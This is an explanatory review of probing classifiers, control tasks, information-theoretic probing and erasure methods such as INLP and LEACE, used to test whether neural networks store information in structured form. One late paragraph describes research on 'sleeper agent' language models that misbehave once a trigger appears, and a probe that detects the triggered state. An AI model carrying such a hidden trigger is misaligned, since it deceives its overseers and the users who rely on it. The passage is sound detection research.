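# Probing and causal interventions as tests of whether neural networks store information in structured form

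## What it would mean for a network to store information in structured form

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies how the trained network should do its job, so researchers have to examine it to learn what information it holds about its input and how that information is arranged. They commonly do this in two ways. They train a probing classifier, a small separate model, to predict some fact about the input from the numbers the network computes while processing it. Or they carry out a causal intervention, changing those numbers and observing the effect on the output. Both methods bear on how the information is arranged. For example, a network may store an object's colour as a separate item that it can reuse wherever colour matters, or only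 mixed with other information in a way that still lets an outsider work out the colour.

### Layers, vectors and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this as a chain of functions, where h₁ = f₀(x) for the input x, h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on until a last function turns the final list into probabilities over the possible answers. Each number in a list is the activation of one neuron. The whole list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A network that reads text computes one vector for each word or word fragment at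 every layer. In engineering, a representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer and position.

Philosophers tend to use the word "representation" more strictly than engineers do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) reserves it for internal entities that stand for something in the world, as the symbol "2" stands for a number. The tests are in good part about whether any vector that engineers call a representation also meets this stricter definition. Chalmers also distinguishes what is active in a system at a given moment from what the system stores. On his account, a network's standing belief that Paris is the capital of France would be in the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, while a judgment active at the moment would be in the activations. Probing and the interventions that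 researchers usually pair with it both work on activations.

One can read a single number out of a representation h by multiplying each activation by a chosen coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients form a vector w, which defines a direction in the space of activations, and the sum w · h measures how far the representation extends along that direction. A direction may line up with one neuron or combine hundreds of them. Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span the floor of a room. Some variables need more than one direction. For example, small networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) place numbers around a circle, which takes two directions to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) discusses this finding.

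### Presence, form and use

"The network represents colour" can mean at least three things: that information about colour is present in the vector, that it is there in an orderly form, or that the network uses it to produce an answer. People often confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is different. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing notions of representation in much the same way.

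For information about a feature of the world to be present in an internal state, the two need only vary together. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, whether or not any part of the tree uses it. Mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence between two quantities, can be high between a system and its surroundings even if no state of the system plays a role that depends on what the state is about. On the most permissive view that Baker and colleagues describe, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of the data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

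The form in which information is stored determines how much processing a reader needs to extract it. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them much further before a simple readout could identify the object. Neuroscientists usually take "simple" to mean linear, a weighted sum of activations, because they assume the next stage of processing could compute one. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, whose contents are available only to somebody with the key. A claim about form therefore always depends on what the reader is assumed to be able to do.

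Whether a network uses information is a causal question. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can carry information that is highly relevant to a goal, in an easily readable format, that the network does not use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a minimal example in which a layer's vector has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a well-organized representation of the world, but the later layers take only Z₂ as input, so the representation has no effect on what the network does.

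Information that can be read from a system may still be irrelevant to its task. A rat trying to get through a maze doesn't need to know the texture of the walls, even if an experimenter could easily read that texture from its brain. The texture becomes relevant if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. Some philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, combine this condition with two others. The internal state must carry information about the property it represents, and the system must use that information for its task. Their example is a computation that compares two faces and stores whether the expressions match. If someone forces the stored value to "different" when both faces are smiling, the final answer should be wrong in the corresponding way.

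A network stores information in structured form when an observer can read each variable separately and change each variable separately, and when later computation combines the variables. A variable is anything that takes different values for different inputs, such as colour or shape. Reading colour separately means that the same method finds it whatever the shape. Changing it separately means, for example, turning red into blue without altering the shape. Combining the variables means that the network takes colour from one place and shape from another and uses them together when the answer depends on both. This last condition concerns the layers after the vector, so inspecting the vector alone cannot establish it. Z₁ fails the condition if later layers don't use it, however neatly it separates the variables. Later layers can also depend heavily on a variable that is not stored separately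 from the others, so showing that they use a variable does not show that it is stored in structured form.

A closely related idea is unified factored representation. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) define it as a representation in which the network encodes each important regularity once and reuses it, and keeps independent factors apart. They illustrate it with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. A small network built by hand can capture the symmetry of the V in a single mechanism, so that changing one weight changes the slope of both arms together, giving y = k|x|. Most networks of the same kind trained from scratch fit the two arms without linking them, and altering their weights does not change the curve in any systematic way. This example concerns changes to weights, whereas structured form as defined above concerns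 activations, but the appeal in both cases is that a single local change has an intelligible effect everywhere.

### World models

The notion of a world model makes some of this exact. Li and colleagues cut a network f in two at some layer, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁ (first apply f₁, then f₂). The first half f₁ takes the input space X to the space Z of internal states, and the second half f₂ takes Z to the output space Y. Behind the input stands a world W, which reaches the network through some process of observation α. In their illustration W is a real living room, α is a camera, and the network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. Let M be a space of simplified world states, such as the robot's place on a floor plan, and let φ₁ be the function that takes the real room to its simplified state. Then Z contains the world model M if there is a readout g from Z to M for which

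φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In words, going straight from the room to the floor plan gives the same result as going through the camera, the first half of the network and the readout. Both φ₁ and g must be simple, and g is typically linear. Otherwise, one could choose any g, define φ₁ to match, and find a world model in everything.

A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple map leads from the raw input to M. Tables of how often words occur near one another already encode parts of the world, including geography, in roughly linear form, so finding city locations encoded in a language model does not by itself show that the network learned a world model.

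So far the definition requires only that the network passes through Z and that M can be computed from Z. Li and colleagues call the model causally complete if the output also passes through M, the simplified world state, which means there is a function φ₂ from M to Y with φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. They expect to find this in small synthetic tasks but doubt that anyone will find it in ChatGPT. A weaker version requires only that M determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that predicts the next character of product reviews, in which other researchers had found a neuron that tracked sentiment. Fixing that neuron's value could make the generated text positive or negative, although the neuron alone could not determine the next character.

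The definition does not require M to have parts. A floor plan of a hundred squares could be represented as a list with one entry for each square, or by a row number and a column number. A network could contain a good world model of either kind, but only the row and column version has separate variables for the network to store.

### Nine objects in two codes

Suppose a network must store which object it was given from a set of nine, with one object for each combination of colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). It could use a table code, with one coordinate for each object. The network sets the input object's coordinate to 1 and the other eight to 0, and later layers give the answer associated with the largest coordinate. It could instead use a factored code, with three coordinates for colour and three for shape, which later layers read separately.

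| Object | Table code | Factored code (colour, then shape) |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0, 1 0 0 |
| red square | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0, 0 1 0 |
| blue circle | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1, 1 0 0 |

Both networks give the same answers for the object's colour, shape and name in all nine cases, so we cannot tell them apart from their answers alone.

Both kinds of code have a history in neuroscience. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses larger versions, taken from Thorpe (1989), under the names "local" and "semi-local". Although the table code is clumsier, it can represent several objects at once without confusing them, such as a red circle and a blue square. In the factored code, that pair activates red, blue, circle and square, and so does a blue circle with a red square.

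The factored code needs fewer dimensions than the table, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) works out how many fewer. If the coordinates hold probabilities, so that a network can represent uncertainty about what it has seen, the nine entries of the table must add up to 1, which leaves eight free dimensions. In the factored code each of the two groups of three must add up to 1, which leaves four. In general, factors with d₁, d₂, … possible states need (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 dimensions jointly and only (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … when factored. With ten factors of three states each, that is 59,048 against 20. The drawback is the confusion Olah describes, now in terms of probability. If a network has narrowed the possibilities to a red circle and a blue square, the table can represent exactly those two, but the factored code can record only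 that the colour is red or blue and the shape circle or square, which also allows a red square and a blue circle. Factoring loses nothing when the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the network has seen the data, the state of one factor gives no further information about another.

Shai and colleagues tested whether networks learn to factor information on their own. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. Each combination of the five outputs appeared as a single arbitrary token, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. To account for 95 per cent of the variation in activations, a joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions and a factored one 10. The trained network needed 11. When the researchers added noise that made factoring lossy, the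 networks still used roughly ten dimensions early in training and used more only later, as further reducing the training loss required it. This is good evidence about how networks lay out information when the data come from separate parts, but a count of dimensions cannot show how later layers combine those parts.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found much less orderly structure. They studied networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained new networks to draw the same pictures using gradient descent, the usual training method. For a picture of a skull, the trained network produced the same output as the bred one but had a different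 internal structure. In the bred network, gradually changing a single weight smoothly opened the skull's mouth. The trained network did the same job separately in several places, which Kumar and colleagues liken to spaghetti code. These are toy networks, and a single picture does little to push gradient descent toward reusable parts, whereas the data in the transformer experiment were built from such parts. Still, the skull networks show that how well a network performs does not determine how it is structured inside.

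### Where a variable might live

Anyone looking for a variable inside a network has to assume something about where it could be. Sutter and colleagues set out three hypotheses.

Under the single-neuron hypothesis, each variable has its own neuron or set of neurons. Bau (2024) observes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that some neurons match recognisable concepts but many do not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron.

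According to the linear hypothesis, a network stores each variable in a subspace, which may span many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No grouping of its neurons matched the expected variables, but rotating the layer's space was enough to reveal them.

Under the non-linear hypothesis, a network may store a variable in any pattern, including patterns that no weighted sum can pick out. Olah shows how four on-off neurons can distinguish sixteen coloured shapes using a code from which most of the colours cannot be read out linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have also developed non-linear codes. Researchers disagree about how far this extends to large models. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts have non-linear encodings, while Geiger and colleagues knew of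 no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown that a causal variable has a non-linear encoding. Both can be right, because a network can encode a concept without its output depending on that concept.

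## What a probing classifier measures

A linear probing classifier, or linear probe, depends on the linear hypothesis because it can recover a variable only as a weighted sum of activations. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe more generally as a supervised model that maps a system's activations to features the researcher defined independently of the system. The definition also sets some limit on which maps the probe may use, and most of the disagreement about probing concerns that limit.

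### From labelled inputs to a held-out score

Researchers start with a trained network and a set of inputs, each labelled with the property of interest. In language research, for example, the inputs might be sentences and the labels the part of speech of each word. The researchers run every input through the network and record the representation at a chosen layer and position. They keep the network's weights frozen, so training the probe doesn't change what the network computes. They then train the probe to predict the labels from some of the recorded representations and test it on the rest.

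A linear probe for a property with several possible values computes

p = softmax(W h + b).

Here h is the representation, W contains one row of coefficients for each possible value, and b is a list of constants called biases. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p for the correct label. A stronger probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the scores. If the probe's accuracy on the held-out data is high, the property is decodable from that layer by that kind of probe.

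A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low on its own. For a lower bound, some researchers use the score from always choosing the most common label, or the same probe's score on simpler representations, such as word vectors that ignore context. Others probe a copy of the network with random weights. For an upper bound, researchers may estimate human performance or train a separate model to predict the property from the raw input.

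A network with random weights can be a strong baseline for a probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training the network. The probes' test error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the untrained layers. Random combinations of pixels, passed through a simple non-linear function, made the digits easier for a linear probe to tell apart.

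Ivanova and colleagues trace probing to neuroscience studies from the early 2000s that trained models to predict what a person was looking at from recordings of brain activity. Belinkov finds the first counterparts for artificial networks in 2015, in work on word vectors. Several groups developed the method further in 2016, including Alain and Bengio, who compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. They trained linear probes to predict an image's class from the layers of ResNet-50, a deep network for classifying photographs. The probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last, with only one small reversal. The decline surprised them, because the training loss puts direct pressure only on the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

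### How strong a probe should be

A probe is itself a learning system. If a representation preserves the whole input, a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn any task from it, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network stores. Some researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can find only what is easy to extract. Others object that a network may store useful properties non-linearly, in which case a linear probe will miss them.

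Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn unaided. They worked with ELMo, a language network that computes a vector for each word in its context, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising the tag that goes with it. They then compared the two accuracies:

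control-task selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned 92.8 per cent of the random tags, so its success on the real ones may owe little to how ELMo organises grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably reduce this memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did reduce it, and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. The linear probes also memorised many of the random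 tags.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its control-task selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from vectors that make the word itself easier to identify, since knowing the word is often enough to predict its tag.

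However, control-task selectivity depends on how much there is to memorise. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) probed a version of BERT, a widely studied language network, that they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Words such as "every" and "no" had so few combinations that the probes easily memorised the random labels, and selectivity was near zero. Longer phrases had so many combinations that the probes scored close to chance on the control task, and subtracting that score did not change the pattern of results. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to design a control task for a property of a whole sentence. Even where the method fits, a high score on random labels shows only that the probe could have reached a high score on the real task by memorising.

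### Amount of information and ease of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues argued against weakening the probe at all. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R carries about a property T, they reasoned, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information between them. This equals H(T) − H(T | R), the uncertainty about T before seeing R minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate it directly, because the true probabilities p of each label given R are unknown. A probe supplies approximate probabilities q, and Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), build on the same formulation. In terms of the probe's expected loss, the relation is

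I(T; R) = H(T) − cross-entropy loss + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss never exceeds the true value, and a better probe brings it closer. On this view, a deliberately weak probe just gives a worse estimate.

The data-processing inequality implies that no computation on a sentence S can add information about a property T, so the network's representation R satisfies I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If the network also gives every sentence a different representation, the sentence can in principle be recovered from R, and the two quantities are equal. In that case, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the input text. An ideal probe would therefore do as well on the raw text as on any layer, and its score would not show what the network had learned.

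Alain and Bengio had already met this puzzle, since their probes performed better on deeper layers even though those layers cannot contain more information than earlier ones. They compared a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. Similarly, layers differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and the main replies to Pimentel and colleagues each try to measure this ease of extraction.

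Voita and Titov (2020), whose proposal Belinkov summarises, measure it by description length. Suppose two people both have the representations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels without compression takes 1,000 bits. In one version of the scheme, the sender transmits a small batch in full, and both people train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total is short if the probe learns a general pattern from a few examples, but long if it has to memorise a separate label for each word, even if it becomes accurate in the end. This fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that training on fewer sentences raised control-task selectivity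 for parts of speech.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell replaced ordinary mutual information with a measure of what an observer can learn from a limited amount of data, given the observer's prior beliefs. This measure does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a property can be easier to learn from one layer than from the layer before it.

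A third reply limits the kind of reader. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any member of V can reach when given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. The usable information is the difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). If V contains every possible function, this difference equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, usable information can increase with depth, as it did for the image classes in ResNet-50.

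This third definition suits the question of structured form best because it makes the assumed reader explicit, though we still have to choose that reader. The usual case for a linear reader is weaker for language networks because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, most transformations between their layers are non-linear. Later layers may therefore be able to use information that a linear probe cannot extract.

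The dispute was smaller in practice than in theory, because Pimentel and colleagues also needed a baseline. They proposed comparing the information in a representation with the information left after applying a fixed "control function" to it. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz showed this criterion to be almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, both mathematically and in experiments.

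### Separating the network's learning from the probe's

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, approach the problem with a structural causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. They tested a language model with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each training text contained the grid before the program ran, the grid afterwards and the list of actions, such as moving forward or turning left, but not the grids in between. To look for these missing states in the model, Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's position and direction after each action, and whether it was facing a rock.

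The rules of the grid world affect the probe's accuracy through the language model's training text, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that test it. Only the training text affects what the language model learned. To isolate its effect, one could train a second language model on text from a world with different rules and check how much worse a probe for the original states does on it. That would take a lot of compute for a large model. Jin and Rinard instead kept the original model and changed the labels. They invented a world in which the actions swap meanings, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left. They then worked out what the intermediate states would have been under those rules and trained a second probe to predict them.

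Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the language model trained in world A and the probe's labels come from world B. Call the real world M and the altered one M′. The quantity of interest is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), but the quantity they can cheaply measure is acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). If

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M),

the measured difference cannot be larger than the one of interest. A positive measurement then guarantees that the language model contributed something. The condition holds in their experiment because the two worlds differ only in which name goes with which action, so neither is harder than the other. The altered labels follow rules just as regular as the real ones, which makes them a fairer comparison than random labels. If the probe were working out the robot's position by itself from a record of the actions, it should do equally well with both sets of rules.

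The difference was positive for linear probes and for probes with one or two hidden layers, but it was much smaller than the raw accuracy. Jin and Rinard separated states at points where training programs could end, which had therefore appeared in training as final grids, from states at other points. On the first group, a probe with two hidden layers was correct about 51 per cent of the time, and the difference was about 15 points. On the second group, it was correct about 58 per cent of the time, but the difference was only about 7 points, so raw accuracy alone would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

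Linear probes gave the lowest results both before and after the subtraction. With a good enough baseline, there is less reason to insist on weak probes, and some risk in doing so. But the method requires knowing what the training data would have looked like under different rules, which is easy for an invented grid world and very hard for a language. Jin and Rinard ask what English text would look like in a world where "dog" was not a noun, and conclude that such a comparison may not be possible for properties like part of speech.

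### Probing for form

Ivanova and colleagues observe that when researchers want to know how a network organises information, the mathematical form of the probe is the hypothesis. A linear probe for a single label tests a simpler hypothesis than the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019), which tests how the vectors for all the words in a sentence are placed relative to one another.

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence with a dependency tree, in which lines connect each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of lines on the path between them, so "dogs" and "cats" are two apart and each is one away from "chase". Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix B, the same for all sentences, such that for any two words i and j

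‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the distance between i and j in the tree.

Squared distances suit trees well. If B maps "chase" to the point (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1), the squared distance between the two nouns is 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the two steps between them in the tree. Training adjusts B to reduce the error over many sentences with known trees. To recover a tree for a new sentence, researchers calculate the distance between every pair of words, then connect all the words using the lines with the smallest total length. A companion probe tests whether the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth in the tree.

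Hewitt and Manning reported that suitable matrices exist for ELMo and BERT but not for their baseline representations. This result is more specific than finding that parts of speech are decodable, because one linear map has to give the right distance for every pair of words in every sentence. But the network's later layers might never use those distances.

A probe can also test form through the choice of examples on which it trains. Take the nine coloured shapes again and train a linear probe to predict colour. In the factored code, the probe can read the three colour coordinates directly. In the table code, it can add up the three coordinates that belong to each colour. For example, this row of coefficients gives a score of 1 to every red object and 0 to the rest:

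1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0

Both codes therefore allow perfect accuracy when all nine objects appear in the probe's training data, and the ordinary procedure cannot tell them apart.

Now suppose the blue triangle is left out of the probe's training data and used only for testing. The network itself must still have been trained on blue triangles, since the question is how it represents them. In the table code, the blue triangle has its own coordinate, which is zero for all eight training objects. If the probe's coefficients start at zero, training never changes the ones for that coordinate. At test time only the biases affect the result, and they favour red and green, because each appears three times in training and blue only twice. The probe therefore misclassifies the blue triangle, although it classifies all eight training objects correctly.

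In the factored code, the probe has learned the coefficient for the blue coordinate from the blue circle and the blue square, and it can apply the same coefficient to a blue triangle. None of the triangles in training were blue, so early in training the probe picks up a slight bias against classifying triangles as blue. This bias fades with further training because gradient descent on data like these tends toward the solution that separates the colours by the widest margin, which relies only on the colour coordinates.

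Held-out combinations thus test whether the same method finds colour whatever the shape, which is part of the definition of structured form. It is best to repeat the test with each pair left out in turn, because some combinations in a real network may follow the general pattern and others may not. The probe should be linear, because one with hidden layers could learn a separate rule for each combination and fail on the new one even if the network's code were factored.

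In a related test with their grid world, Jin and Rinard trained probes only on states the language model had seen as final grids and tested them on states at other points in the program, and also did the reverse. The accuracy that remained after the subtraction was positive in both directions, which shows that the probes had learned something more general than a list of their training cases. Because the split was by point in the program rather than by combination of properties, the test does not show that the model stores position and direction as separate variables.

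### Decodable but unused

A probe can succeed without any help from its own strength, on a variable stored in perfect order, and the network may still not use that variable. Geiger and colleagues prove this with a network small enough to write out in full. It takes three digits, i, j and k, and returns their sum. Its hidden layer has three units, which compute

i + j,  i + j + k,  and k.

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network copies the middle unit. Someone who probed the first unit for i + j and the third for k would find both with perfect accuracy, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

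Changing a unit exposes the mistake. For the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Suppose we replace the first unit's value with 9, its value for the input 4, 5, 6. If the network added its first and third units, the output would now be 12, but it is still 6. A control task would not have revealed the mistake, because the probe here is the identity function, which reads off the unit's value and cannot memorise anything.

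A trained network can also encode properties that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this. As Belinkov describes the design, they built training sets in which every example had the same value for some property of the sentence. For example, every sentence might be in the past tense. The property therefore could not help a network choose between answers, but probes could still learn to predict it from networks trained on these sets. In a further experiment, which Ivanova and colleagues describe, the researchers inserted a property at random into half of the inputs of a synthetic dataset, and probes could decode that property too.

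A likely explanation is that networks keep some information they do not need. Even untrained layers pass on a lot of information about their input, as the digit experiment showed, and training that does not reward keeping a property may not reward removing it either. A probe could succeed for the same reason on a property that the task does need.

Probe results still give some evidence about whether a model uses a property, particularly when they measure how easily the property can be extracted. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the more easily a property could be extracted, as measured by description length, the more a model's predictions agreed with it. But he also cites Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who randomised the weights of different layers to find which mattered most when a model went on to learn a task. These were not always the layers where probes for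 that task did best. Researchers who want to test whether the model uses a property therefore add an intervention. They may erase the property and see whether the output changes, a method called amnesic probing, or alter it, as in studies of networks trained on the board game Othello.

### What a failed probe shows

Some early studies treated low accuracy as evidence that a property was absent from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists this as an inappropriate use of probing. Low accuracy can also mean that the probe is too weak to extract the property. For example, a linear probe would fail on a code like the one Olah describes, where no weighted sum recovers most of the colours, even though the code contains them.

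In *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model that chooses one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. The model, Gemma-4-31B, read a description of a small network of states with two branches and answered A or B. A linear-style probe then used the activations from just before the answer to pick the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. The networks came in pairs, and the probe succeeded only if it was right for both, which would happen about 2.8 per cent of the time by chance. Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance. Over 293 pairs, the probe succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's own choice succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time.

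This failure does not establish that the model had no representation of the rejected path, because later checks found a flaw in the probe. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label, and with those vectors it could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. Sion then built a new test in which the probe first had to pass checks on information known to be available. It passed them, but its accuracy on the rejected path was 52.1 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent (p = 0.18). This second failure is more informative because the probe had been shown to work, though it concerns only one kind of probe, in one model, at one point before the answer.

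Sion originally planned to probe for the final state of the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot worlds, that state was the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by picking up a number from the text, even if the model had not followed the path.

A failed linear probe can be more useful for testing whether a variable is stored in structured form than for testing whether it is present at all. If the probe has enough data and passes the relevant checks, its failure is evidence that the variable is not stored linearly at the place probed. The variable may still be there in some other form.

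### How researchers word probing claims in 2026

Belinkov found that early papers described successful probes in terms of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining them, and that some took a probe's success as an indication of how the network did its task. By 2026 the recommended wording is more cautious. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers or check for sensitive information, and as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. They do not accept that a successful probe shows the network uses the property. They also ask researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, and check that results hold across different random seeds and data splits. Sion distinguishes representing a possible future from actively computing it, and holds that decoding such a representation does not establish that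 the network is computing that future.

If Pimentel and colleagues are right, every layer that keeps inputs distinct contains information about almost any property that can be worked out from the input. A claim that a layer contains such information is therefore testable only if it names the kind of probe and the baseline. For example, it might state that a linear probe predicts the property on held-out data better from the tenth layer than from the word vectors at the input.

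Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as an indication that the year was 2024, and then to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the average activations for the two. None of these examples needed to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Scores along the resulting direction separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the trigger changing the activations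 so much that many directions separate the two groups. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate variable for danger.

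## Removing information to see whether the network needs it

If a network relies on a property that a probe can read, erasing that property from its representations should make its answers worse. Neuroscientists use the same reasoning in lesion studies, where they infer what a brain region does from the abilities an animal loses when that region is damaged. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erase a property from the representation at one layer, pass the altered vector through the remaining layers, and compare the new answers with the old ones. They do not train the network further, so the test measures its existing behavior.

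It is hard to erase Z without erasing anything else. Researchers don't know in advance where a network stores a property, so they have to locate it using labelled examples, usually by training a probe.

### Two ways to erase a property

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a three-step procedure designed mainly to remove attributes such as gender from text representations so that later decisions could not depend on them.

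1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along the probe's direction. For a probe with a single direction w, this gives x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w. Now w · x′ = 0 for every input, so the probe is useless.
3. Train a new probe on the altered representations. If it still beats guessing, remove its direction as well, and repeat.

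Step 2 moves every representation into the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the probe gives a score of zero. One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry part of the information. The aim is what Ravfogel and colleagues call linear guarding, which means that no linear classifier can predict the property better than always guessing the most common label. In practice, the researcher stops when the latest probe fails.

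Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men, the 7,500 most strongly associated with women, and a set of neutral words. At first a linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, about what guessing would give. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, so much of the gender information remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

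Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated search with a formula. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- The average representation is the same for every value of the property.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the property.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

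The first condition implies the third. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group of inputs is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, the predictor can do no better than if it saw that vector every time.

The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that covaries with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives equal group averages. Of all the linear maps (with an added constant) that do so, this one changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. For a property with two values it removes a single direction, whereas INLP may remove hundreds.

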